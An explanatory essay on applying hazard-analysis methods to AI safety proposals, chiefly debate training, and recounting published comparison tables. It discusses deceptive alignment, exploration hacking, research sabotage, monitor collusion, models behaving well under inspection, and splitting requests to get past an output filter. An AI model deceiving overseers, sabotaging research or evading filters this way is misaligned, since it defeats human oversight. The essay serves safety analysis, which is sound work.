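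The AND and OR gates in a fault tree need to be grouped carefully. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree with four branches for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election: AI produces convincing fake media AND human oversight fails to detect it OR targeted messages deliver it to persuadable voters OR recommendation algorithms amplify it. They do not show how to group these branches. If the AND joins only the first two, targeted delivery alone is enough to cause the top event, even without convincing media to deliver. It makes more sense to require the fake media and any one of the other three, although a successful campaign might well need several.

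A fault tree covers only one top event and only the causes that the analyst considers realistic. Each event in it either happens or does not. J does not fit this well, because people's ability to judge programs will usually decline gradually as the programs get harder. The analyst therefore has to choose a cut-off, such as reviewers missing more than half of the serious flaws.

*Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) applies Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal theory of causation, under which each event in a minimal cut set can be a cause, but the set as a whole is not. The cut sets list the combinations of events that would be enough for an accident. After a real accident, investigators still have to find out which of those events took place.

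### Event trees and bow-tie diagrams

An event tree starts where the fault tree ends, after flawed programs have reached users. It branches on whether anyone notices the flaws and, if so, whether the company withdraws the assistant before an attacker exploits one. The outcomes range from an embarrassing recall to a serious breach.

Touzet and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model capable of highly convincing phishing (fraudulent messages) without sufficient safeguards. The outcome then depends on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether the attacks compromise critical infrastructure. Possible outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid.

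The probability on each branch has to take account of everything that has already happened. In the coding example, the share of all security flaws that users normally notice would probably overstate their chance of catching these ones, because flaws that have already got past the judges and reviewers are probably harder to spot than most. If J was the reason they got through, users may be no better than the judges and reviewers at recognising them.

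Engineers can combine the two kinds of tree, using an event tree to set out the possible sequences of events and fault trees to estimate the chance that each safeguard fails. The combined analysis can be very large. According to NASA, one for the Space Shuttle can include tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

A bow-tie diagram shows a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the event, and barriers on the right to limit the damage. Touzet and colleagues use "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" as the critical event. The causes include deceptive alignment, and the preventive barriers include interpretability tools, which help researchers examine the inside of a model. The barriers on the right are an internationally coordinated shutdown, human oversight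 and a prepared incident response.

The diagram is easy to explain to people who have never seen a fault tree, but it can make barriers look more independent than they are. In this example, human oversight is meant to limit the damage after humans have lost effective control. That could still work if the overseers are responsible for other systems that the agent depends on, but not if they oversee the agent itself, because the critical event has already removed that barrier.

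### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Some accidents happen even though no part has failed in the usual sense. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. An FMEA might miss this because each part can appear to have worked correctly.

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes a flight simulator in which pilots kept breaking the brake pedals, although the pedals in the real aircraft held up. The simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft stops, so they pressed longer and harder than necessary. Changing the software to provide this feedback was a better solution than strengthening the pedals, which would have left the cause in place.

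System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) therefore focuses on commands and feedback. It has four stages. Touzet and colleagues suggest applying it to a company's pipeline for releasing a large language model.

The team first decides which losses it wants to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. Here, one loss is people's lives, and another might be the service's usefulness to doctors and scientists. The matching hazards are that the service gives a user instructions for making a pathogen, and that it withholds information a doctor needs. A hazard has to describe the state of the whole system, so "the filter breaks" would not qualify. Thomas, who wrote the handbook's chapter on the basic method, also advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it doesn't specify what the team should prevent.

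Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. Touzet and colleagues' pipeline has two controllers. An automated "policy engine" checks the model's outputs against company policy, and a policy team monitors the model after release. Suppose the engine can allow or block an answer, and the policy team can overrule the engine and change its rules.

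The team can do this well only if it knows when the engine makes a mistake. If the engine reports only the answers it blocks, the team will not learn about harmful answers that get through. The diagram can show this missing feedback before anyone has thought of a particular attack.

The third stage is to look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in some circumstances. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, or give one that causes a hazard. It may also give the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time. For the command to block an answer, the four possibilities might be:

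- The engine does not block pathogen instructions when a user disguises the request.
- The engine blocks an answer when a doctor asks how to treat an infection.
- The engine blocks an answer after the user has already read half of the instructions.
- The policy team lifts a temporary block on a topic before engineers have fixed the weakness behind it.

Each entry should name the controller, the command, how it goes wrong, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances are essential because they can make a normally useful command dangerous. An aircraft's automatic brakes are normally meant to brake, but braking is dangerous during take-off. Similarly, blocking an answer protects people in one conversation and may harm them in another.

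The unsafe control action in Touzet and colleagues' paper is that the engine authorises a laboratory protocol in response to a disguised request and the human override comes too late. In the handbook's format, these would be separate entries because two controllers are involved. Separating them is useful because better detection of disguised requests would help the engine, but the human team might need more staff at night.

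In the last stage, the analysts work out why each unsafe control action might occur. For example, the engine might check each message separately, which would let a user split a forbidden request across ten harmless-looking ones. The analysts also look for cases in which a controller gives the right command but it is not carried out properly, as when the policy team orders a block that reaches only some of the company's servers. Touzet and colleagues' scenario, in which a malicious person obtains instructions for a new pathogen, describes the harm but does not explain why the engine let the request through.

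*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) reports on a more formal way to carry out this stage. The method made the analysis more rigorous and repeatable, and often revealed previously unknown flaws. But it has more steps and rules, so it takes longer to teach.

Adding a safeguard also adds a controller, which can give unsafe commands of its own. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. The analysts therefore have to revise the control structure and repeat the stages after each change.

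### Aspect-oriented hazard analysis

A fault tree could break down each of the debate safety case's three routes to an unacceptable outcome, but it would not help much to find a fourth. Wisakanto and colleagues designed aspect-oriented hazard analysis for this wider search, as part of their method for estimating the likelihood and severity of the harms an AI system could cause.

The method sorts aspects of an AI system into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning or persuasion. Domain knowledge is what it knows about potentially dangerous subjects, such as computer security or biology. Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, including access to other software. Impact domains are where harm would occur, whether among individuals, in society or in the natural world.

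Assessors go through these aspects one at a time. For each, they suppose that it reaches the highest level plausible for the system while the others stay the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. Assessors also consider how aspects might interact.

Assessors of the debate proposal might start by supposing that its research agent became far more persuasive but could still communicate only through its research papers. The agent might convince the company to relax the rules for its next run. With more knowledge of how the company trains its models, it might recommend training data that gives the next model a hidden flaw. This could count as sabotage, but the damage would appear in a different system, perhaps months after the company had reset the data centre.

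Raising an affordance leads to other problems. If the company extended each run from 12 hours to a month, the agent could take many more actions before the reset. For the impact domain, assessors could leave the agent unchanged and suppose that researchers rely on its papers so completely that nobody repeats the experiments. Ordinary mistakes would then do more damage, even if the agent had no harmful goals.

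The method also distinguishes harms caused by incompetence, as when an agent misreads an experiment, from harms caused by competence, as when it plans an act of sabotage and succeeds. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, but consider them harder to test for. Standard metrics such as accuracy measure how often a system fails at a task, but in these cases the system does the task well and the result is harmful.

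An AI system may also combine the two, because its abilities are uneven. It could be very good at planning but poor at foreseeing side effects, and so carry out a dangerous plan efficiently.

Below the four categories, the method has more detailed levels that end in individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues give examples but do not claim to cover every hazard. Assessors have to add hazards relevant to their own system, and can borrow from catalogues in other fields. For instance, the phishing entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of cyberattack techniques, might lead assessors to consider an AI system that uses its knowledge of psychology to tailor a fraudulent message to each victim.

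Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible for finding neglected harms, but it leaves much of the work of comparing safety proposals undone. For example, an analyst may know that a persuasive agent could mislead researchers without knowing whether debate training would prevent it.

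### Choosing a method

These methods are better at raising a possible failure than at showing that it is realistic, as the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate illustrates. Debaters have to find the mistakes in their opponents' arguments, so an analyst filling in an FMEA worksheet would probably have written "the debater cannot find the mistake" early on. But it took experiments with human debaters to show how serious the problem was.

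They also raise different possibilities, as the table summarises.

| Method | What it finds | What it tends to miss | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Single failures, with their causes and checks | Combinations of failures, and harm when every part works | The steps of a technique are settled |
| HAZOP | Departures from an intended flow of data or feedback | Mistakes in the intention itself | The team can draw the flows and include people who know them well |
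| Fault tree | Combinations of failures and causes shared by several safeguards | Accidents that nobody chose as a top event | One outcome is clearly unacceptable |
| Event tree or bow-tie | What could happen after a safeguard fails | Shared causes, unless fault trees support the diagram | The team is planning how to limit damage |
| STPA | Missing feedback and badly timed or mistaken commands | How likely each failure is | People's roles and the controls on the system are known |
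| Aspect-oriented analysis | Harms outside the proposal's own list | Why a particular technique fails | The range of possible harms is still unclear |

Aspect-oriented analysis is a reasonable first step for a proposal that exists only on paper, because it helps the team decide which outcomes to worry about. FMEA and HAZOP can then identify causes, and a fault tree can show which causes combine or affect more than one safeguard. In the debate example, the FMEA worksheet and the HAZOP guide words both led to the simulated judge. If the company also used that judge to review the finished system, the fault tree would show it as a possible single cause of failure in both training and review.

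STPA becomes more useful once the proposal specifies who will run the system. "Train by debate" does not specify who can stop a run or what they can see during it. Buhl and colleagues' plan includes a data centre, updates and resets, so analysts can begin drawing a control structure and fill in the rest as the design develops.

Few teams will have time for every method. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes STPA as labour-intensive and reliant on experts. After interviewing 30 people who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies, Rismani and colleagues concluded that FMEA and STPA could usefully structure that work but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. If a team can manage only one analysis of a proposal with several safeguards, a small fault tree is probably the best choice. It can fit on one page and may reveal that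 the safeguards all depend on the same people's ability to recognise a bad answer.

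## Comparing proposals in a table

An FMEA worksheet or a fault tree covers one proposal at a time. To choose between proposals, researchers have to ask the same questions about all of them. The answers fit conveniently in a table, with a row for each proposal and a column for each question. Three published comparisons have roughly this form. They cover some of the same techniques, including debate, but a good rating means something different in each.

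### Eleven proposals and four criteria

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* is the oldest of the three. Its four criteria are outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the work that people want advanced AI for.

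Hubinger assesses eleven proposals on four criteria and writes a short discussion for each of the 44 entries instead of giving a score. Most of the discussions explain what the answer depends on and leave the question open.

One of the firmer verdicts is that STEM AI, a proposal to train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, is probably not outer aligned. Hubinger judged outer alignment by imagining a model that does as well as possible in training. The best possible problem-solver would probably seek resources and influence to solve its problems, which could bring it into conflict with people. The proposal might still be safe if inspection tools could ensure that the model only ever reasoned about its assigned problems, which may be easier if it does not model human behaviour. But even a model that reasons only about mathematics could create another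 model that reasons about other things.

STEM AI also has a performance weakness that none of the other ten proposals has. It might help to cure major diseases, but it could not help researchers align later systems, because its safety depends on keeping it from thinking about people. It could therefore produce powerful new technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer.

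Hubinger left most of the questions about debate open. In the version he compared, each debater has tools for inspecting the other and can win by showing the judge signs that its opponent is being deceptive. Outer alignment then depends on whether honest and helpful advice is the most likely way to win. It may not be, since an argument with many parts could be harder to defend even when it is true.

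Inner alignment is difficult in debate for two reasons. The second debater has to defend an answer it does not believe, so a rule against deception would somehow have to allow for that. The debaters also need examples of deception to learn to catch it, and producing those examples seems to require the deceptive models that developers are trying to avoid.

Training a system against copies of itself has worked well for games such as Go and StarCraft, but debate needs human judges, who can get through far fewer rounds. In theory, debate with cross-examination could let arbitrarily strong debaters convince a judge with limited computing power of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are too long for anyone to read. For two rival proposals, the equivalent result covers only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Hubinger warned that this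 difference may be very small in practice, since no real model is arbitrarily strong.

Seven of the 11 proposals use AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, and add a separate check for deception or other dangerous behaviour. Five of these use some form of amplification, one uses debate, and one uses recursive reward modelling, in which people train a model on their feedback and then use it to help them give feedback to the next model.

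Five of these seven proposals also use the same check, relaxed adversarial training. It penalises the model throughout training whenever an overseer thinks the model might cause a catastrophe, because a model inspected only at intervals might already be deceptive and hiding it. But the model might learn only to look safe to the overseer. Inner alignment in all five depends largely on whether the overseer can keep steering the model away from deception, so a developer choosing among them would have far fewer than five independent options.

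Hubinger had to pick one version of each proposal and cautioned that its supporters might describe it differently. The competitiveness judgments are also dated, since Hubinger's example of a successful predictive model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

### Research agendas and the problems they address

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers much more work, with about 800 links to papers, posts and other material. The reviewers grouped this work into about 70 research agendas and matched agendas with problems from a list of 13.

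The list comes from *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) by David "davidad" Dalrymple. In the list, superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and a pivotal process is a course of action that would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. The table's counts of agendas for each problem come from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* page (2025).

| Problem | Agendas |
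|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may carry over badly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are complex and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Advanced agents tend to seek survival and resources, whatever their final goals | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape, for instance by means of hidden messages | 8 |
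| An AI with a goal has reason to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| Pivotal processes should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| People cannot bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds and goals are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Pivotal processes probably require plans too complex for people to understand | 0 |

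An agenda can count towards several problems. There are 128 matches in all, and the top three problems account for 79 of them.

In *Methodology*, the reviewers describe each match as their "best guess" about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded. The 29 in the top row is therefore the number of agendas aimed at that problem, not the number likely to solve it. An agenda without a match may still help.

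Arb Research acknowledges that its reviewers were not specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. They used only public information and mostly captured problems already clear enough for researchers to write papers about. They first sorted the links with help from language models, found that this left systematic gaps, and then went through the material by hand. Ten people reviewed the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

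Some of the matches are surprising. Arb Research matched weak-to-strong generalization with only one problem, that AI could hack the software supervising it. The technique is for supervising a model more capable than its supervisor, so the problem of AI fooling human supervisors seems at least as relevant. Activation engineering, a close relative of representation engineering, also has only one match, the difficulty of specifying human values.

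The zero in the last row is doubtful too, because at least one agenda probably belongs there. Dalrymple wrote the list to explain how a proposal called Safeguarded AI would deal with each of the 13 problems. For plans too complex to understand, people would check a formal specification, which is much simpler than the plan, and software would then verify that the plan meets it. The review covers Dalrymple's work under Guaranteed-Safe AI, an agenda for producing AI outputs with a quantitative guarantee of meeting such a specification. Arb Research matched that agenda with five problems, but not with the problem of plans too complex to understand.

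A list written to explain one proposal may suit that proposal better than its rivals. The reviewers call the problems "noncanonical" and present them as one view of the field. The counts are a reasonable guide to where researchers are focusing, but the small numbers could easily change if another team did the matching.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Arb Research lists Dung and Mai's paper among the critiques of the industry's usual approach, which is to adjust models repeatedly on the basis of their outputs. Dung and Mai ask when each technique might stop working. They consider only techniques that make a system safe through its training or design, leaving out monitoring, safety testing and regulation. They also concentrate on failure modes that could affect many different techniques:

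- Evaluation difficulty: judging whether a task was done well is not much easier than doing it.
- Capability growth: AI becomes extremely capable, or its capabilities advance very quickly or in sudden jumps.
- Collusion: AI systems tend to collude against techniques that use some of them to monitor, align or control others.
- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay it.
- Deceptive alignment: strong tendencies towards it appear early in a model's development.
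- Emergent misalignment: someone creates, by accident or on purpose, the conditions in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Dangerous generalization: what a model learns in alignment training carries over badly to new situations.

In the table below, a tick means the technique does not suffer from the failure mode, a cross means it does, and a question mark means the answer is unclear or mixed.

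| Technique | Evaluation difficulty | Capability growth | Collusion | Safety tax | Deceptive alignment | Emergent misalignment | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| RLAIF | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ? | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| RLHF | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Iterated amplification | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
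| Representation engineering | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✓ | ? | ? | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The table has 27 crosses, 19 ticks and 3 question marks. Dangerous generalization is the most common failure mode, with crosses for six of the seven techniques. Scientist AI is the exception because its safety depends on not being an agent rather than on alignment training.

The marks come from theoretical arguments, some much stronger than others. The marks for safety tax are fairly straightforward. RLHF has a tick because companies want it anyway, since it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult users. Iterated amplification has a cross because a person has to break down every task, which is expensive. Scientist AI also has a cross because it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers would have a strong reason to choose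 something else. The mark for debate is uncertain. Long exchanges in front of human judges are expensive, but a model could replace the judges, or a small amount of debate training might be enough.

RLHF fails when AI is extremely capable because people cannot rate work far beyond their own understanding. Researchers designed debate to address this problem, but Dung and Mai think that beyond some level of capability, people probably could no longer follow the arguments. They compare such judges to gorillas judging a debate between humans. Iterated amplification has a tick in the table because the person who breaks down the tasks largely controls which skills the AI learns. That person may also limit how capable the system can become, which adds to the safety tax.

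Representation engineering has a tick for emergent misalignment because researchers have linked that behaviour to particular patterns inside models, which the technique could probably suppress. It has a cross for deceptive alignment because developers apply it after a model has acquired its capabilities. A model that had become deceptive by then might fool the technique or prevent people from using it. It also has a cross for generalization because training on a model's internal patterns could teach the model to deceive more effectively.

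### Which techniques share failures

Two techniques can cover each other's gaps only if their crosses are in different columns. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows with six crosses each, so a developer who used both would still have all six gaps. RLHF shares five crosses with each of them and four with debate.

Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, dangerous generalization. Scientist AI and representation engineering share none, and would still share none if both of Scientist AI's question marks became crosses. The probability that two proposals fail together depends not only on these counts but also on how likely each condition is and whether several occur together.

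Dung and Mai draw three main recommendations from the table. First, they consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because these have the fewest failure modes, and suggest that publicly funded projects might be better able than private companies to accept the cost. They prefer Scientist AI because it does not need people to label data and has no obvious limit on its performance. Second, they want much more research on adding debate to ordinary training, so that developers could combine it with representation engineering. Third, they want research on how models generalize from alignment training.

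They also argue for political action, both to make developers more willing to accept safety taxes and to influence the course of AI development. Influencing its course would help because most of the techniques have trouble with extreme or sudden advances.

### A recount

The table does not always match Dung and Mai's explanations. For iterated amplification, they write that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to deception or collusion, yet the deception and collusion cells both have ticks. For Scientist AI, they conclude that capability growth "is a failure mode", but the cell has a question mark. All three discrepancies appear in both the October 2025 preprint and the 2026 conference paper.

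The explanations are probably the better guide. Under the paper's definition, a non-negligible chance of failure is enough for a cross, and the explanations give reasons to expect at least that much risk. Scientist AI might develop goals of its own once it became capable enough, or people might misuse it. Even without goals, it might be able to manipulate people into giving it access to more tools. Later in the paper, Dung and Mai also treat iterated amplification as vulnerable to early deceptive alignment. The case for changing the collusion mark is weaker because it rests on a single sentence.

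Changing all three cells gives 30 crosses, 17 ticks and 2 question marks. The effects on the recommendations are uneven.

| Recommendation | Support in the original table | Support after the recount |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue Scientist AI | 1 cross, the fewest of all | 2 crosses, level with representation engineering |
| Pursue iterated amplification | 2 crosses, level with representation engineering | 4 crosses |
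| Combine debate with representation engineering | 1 shared failure mode | No change |
| Study generalization from alignment training | 6 of 7 techniques affected | No change |
| Influence the course of AI development | 4 of 7 techniques affected by capability growth | 5 of 7 affected |

Iterated amplification loses most of its appeal. It now has four crosses, including the same two as representation engineering, so it would fill neither of that technique's gaps, and its safety tax is far higher. Even in the original table it had no clear advantage, because both techniques had two crosses and representation engineering had a much lower safety tax.

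Scientist AI does better, since it still shares no failure mode with representation engineering, although it now shares one, capability growth, with RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and debate. Dung and Mai think developers could conceivably combine Scientist AI with techniques such as representation engineering, but only experiments could show whether this works. The case for public spending on costly proposals now depends mainly on Scientist AI.

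The paper's discussion of its results contains two more discrepancies, both about representation engineering. Dung and Mai describe its safety tax as "moderate", although elsewhere they call it a low-cost procedure and give it a tick. They also write as if it avoided dangerous generalization. If it did, debate and representation engineering would share no failure mode, but only five techniques would be prone to dangerous generalization, and the recommendation to study that failure mode depends on there being six. The cross should probably stay, because a specific argument supports it.

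### One tick for debate

The recommendation to combine debate with representation engineering still holds after the recount, but it depends heavily on one cell. Representation engineering has crosses for deceptive alignment and dangerous generalization. Debate's only tick is for deceptive alignment, so by the table's marks, that tick is all it adds to the pair.

The argument for the tick is that a successful debate can reveal deceptive alignment because, according to formal results, honest strategies succeed in debate. But those results assume that the debaters play well, and a deceptively aligned model might stop training from producing good play by never trying the arguments that would expose it (exploration hacking). Hubinger also saw no clear way to rule out deceptive alignment in debate, even with tools for inspecting the debaters.

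A question mark would be fairer. If the mark became a cross, debate would fail under both conditions that defeat representation engineering, so using the two together would cover no more failure modes than representation engineering alone.

Representation engineering may also look better in the table than it is. Dung and Mai point out that it could fail if important behaviours do not correspond to stable patterns inside the model. This failure mode is specific to interpretability techniques, so it has no column in a table of general ones. The table also has no column for a failure specific to debate, judges who are easier to persuade of falsehoods. Leaving out such failures makes sense when the aim is to find shared gaps, but it makes the number of crosses a poor measure of how safe a technique is.

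### What the marks leave out

A cross does not show how soon a technique would fail. RLHF and debate both have crosses for capability growth, but RLHF may stop working once models produce answers that people cannot check. Debate might last much longer, because the judge only has to follow the arguments. This difference would matter a great deal to a developer who needed a technique for the next generation of models.

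Crosses in the same column can also stand for different conditions. RLHF has trouble with very high capability, however gradually it arrives. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have trouble with sudden jumps, because a supervisor from one generation may be too weak for the next. If progress were slow and steady, RLHF might eventually fail while the other two kept working. If Dung and Mai had used separate columns for the level of capability and the size of jumps in capability, RLHF and weak-to-strong generalization would have shared four failure modes instead of five.

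Adding up the crosses gives every column the same weight, even if one condition is much more likely than another or would do far more damage. It can also count the same weakness twice. RLHF has one cross for extreme capability and another for tasks that are hard to evaluate, both because raters cannot tell good answers from bad ones. Representation engineering's two crosses both concern deception. Merging those two columns would leave representation engineering with one cross, the same number as Scientist AI has in the original table.

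The table also has no column for whether two techniques can work together. Developers can apply representation engineering to a model that has already learned most of its skills, but debate, as its designers usually describe it, assumes that a system acquires its skills and its alignment in the same process. Two techniques with few shared crosses may therefore be difficult to combine, which is why Dung and Mai want research on fitting debate into ordinary training.

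The safety tax is the hardest column to compare with the others. The other six mostly concern how AI systems behave or how hard they are to supervise, whereas this one concerns whether developers will use the technique at all. That may depend on the developer, since a public laboratory with a large budget might accept the cost of Scientist AI when a company in a close race would not. Without this column, Scientist AI has no crosses in the original table and one after the recount. Iterated amplification has one in the original and three after the recount, so on the revised marks it falls behind representation engineering even when the safety tax is left out.

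A second technique also cannot make up for a high safety tax the way it can for a technical weakness. Suppose a company plans to use Scientist AI together with representation engineering. The two share no crosses, so no single condition in the table defeats both. But if the company decides that Scientist AI is too expensive, it will have only representation engineering, which early deceptive alignment would be enough to defeat. In a fault tree, the company's refusal to pay for Scientist AI and early deceptive alignment would form a two-member minimal cut set. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to pay for Scientist AI, which would make the first member of that set probable.

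## Ranking failure modes by severity and likelihood

Counting crosses in a table treats every failure mode as equally important. A company preparing to train a model by debate might have a list of 30 ways the training could fail but only enough staff to work on five. Some of those failures might only waste the judges' time, while others could let an agent sabotage research. To choose which five to work on, the company needs to estimate how bad each failure would be and how likely it is.

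### The risk priority number

In many FMEA worksheets, the team gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence (O) is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection (D) is how likely the existing checks are to miss it, so a 10 means they almost certainly would. The risk priority number is the product S × O × D, and the team works on the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

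Here is how a team might score two failure modes from the debate safety case: exploration hacking, in which a debater holds back a winning argument during training, and the judges' bias towards long answers.

| Failure mode | S | O | D | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration hacking | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| Judges favour long answers | 4 | 8 | 3 | 96 |

The scores are invented, and the occurrence score for exploration hacking would be hard to base on evidence, since even Buhl and colleagues' concern about it rests mainly on a hunch. A sceptical colleague who changed that score from 3 to 1 would get 81 and rank the judges' bias first.

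The main problem is the multiplication, which better data would not fix. A failure scored 10 × 1 × 10 and another scored 5 × 5 × 4 both come to 100, although only the first is catastrophic. The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without showing how far apart they are. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but it could be twice as bad or a million times as bad. If the team relabelled its top severity grade from 10 to 20, the grades would stay in the same order and add no new information, but the first failure's product would double to 200.

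In 2019, the trade bodies of the American and German car industries published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the risk priority number with action priorities. The team still scores severity, occurrence and detection, then looks up the combination in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority for action. Severity carries the most weight, so scores of 10, 4 and 2, with a product of 80, give high priority, while 5, 5 and 4, with a product of 100, give low priority.

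The table still gives low priority to the catastrophic failure in the earlier example, which has an occurrence score of 1. Every failure with that score gets low priority, because the handbook reserves it for causes that prevention has eliminated. With a score of 2, the same failure would get high priority. An AI developer could not currently justify a 1 for most failures of training, so the table would work reasonably well if the team used the scale as the handbook intends.

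### When the failure is deception

In their worksheet row on deceptive alignment, Touzet and colleagues rate its severity as catastrophic, its occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detecting it as extremely low. They conclude that its extreme criticality justifies a large investment in further analysis and prevention. As a risk priority number, though, the row might come to only 10 × 2 × 10 = 200, while a moderate failure rated 6 on all three scales would get 216.

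A detection score measured on one model may be wrong for the next, even if the check stays the same. A deceptive model may behave well because it recognises the inspection, and a more capable successor may recognise it more often. A factory can measure how often its inspections catch cracked parts and expect the rate to hold, because cracked parts do not respond to being inspected.

Poor detection also distorts the occurrence score. Suppose a check catches 1% of deceptive answers. If a team applies it to 1,000 answers, 100 of which are deceptive, there is a 37% chance that it finds nothing. If the team then lowered the occurrence score, it would be giving the failure a lower priority because it is hard to detect, when the detection score is meant to give such failures a higher one. Until someone has tested the check on models known to be deceptive, the team should probably leave detection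 at 10 and rank such failures by severity and likelihood.

### Bands with written criteria

An alternative to scores is a set of bands with written definitions, so that two people who choose the same band mean roughly the same thing. Touzet and colleagues describe a version by Wisakanto and colleagues that has six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine likelihood levels, each covering a stated range of odds. A matrix assigns each combination of severity and likelihood to one of ten risk levels.

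Assessors estimate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. With values of 50%, 10% and 2%, the result is 0.1%. Assessors can multiply these numbers, unlike the FMEA scores, because a probability of 20% is twice a probability of 10%. For a research agent trained by debate, the second probability could be the chance that an agent capable of sabotage attempts it.

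*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a five-band severity scale. The top band, "catastrophic", covers outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new AI-specific precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

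Two of the results show why a single average is a poor way to rank risks. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers had the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competition 16.6%, although the margins of error overlap. A company mainly worried about the worst outcomes would have some reason to put dangerous capabilities first.

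Written criteria can also be faulty. In this study, the "severe" band covers losses of $100 million to $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither "severe" nor "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the criteria could move a risk across the 10% line, and that the criteria for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

Bands can also describe the strength of the evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies on whether they measure what they are meant to measure and whether their results apply outside the laboratory. Its overall judgement was "weak plausibility", which it attributes to immature testing methods rather than low risk. A team ranking failure modes needs to distinguish weak evidence from low risk, because a failure mode with weak evidence may need an experiment before the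 team ranks it low.

### Asking experts for probabilities

New AI systems have few records from which to calculate probabilities, so most estimates come from experts. People tend to overestimate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind, such as a recent and well-publicised failure. Structured elicitation is meant to limit such biases. In the Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used, experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction as the method's core principles.

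*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used a modified version with nine cybersecurity experts. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated each quantity again.

The answers varied in quality. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, and Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the experts scored from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value and gave an estimate three times lower than it, although the question was how much AI would help attackers. All nine experts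 could also agree on an estimate that is wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the proper use and limits of expert elicitation for the most advanced AI as underexplored.

### From ranges to a range of outcomes

Monte Carlo simulation combines uncertain estimates without reducing each to a single number. A computer draws a random value from each estimate's range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is.

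Suppose a company wants to estimate the yearly cost of security flaws in programs by a coding assistant that it trained by debate. Its experts give three ranges, each with a 90% chance of containing the true value:

- Debate training leaves serious flaws in 50 to 200 programs a year.
- The review before release misses 10% to 40% of them.
- Each flawed program that gets through costs $2,500 to $40,000.

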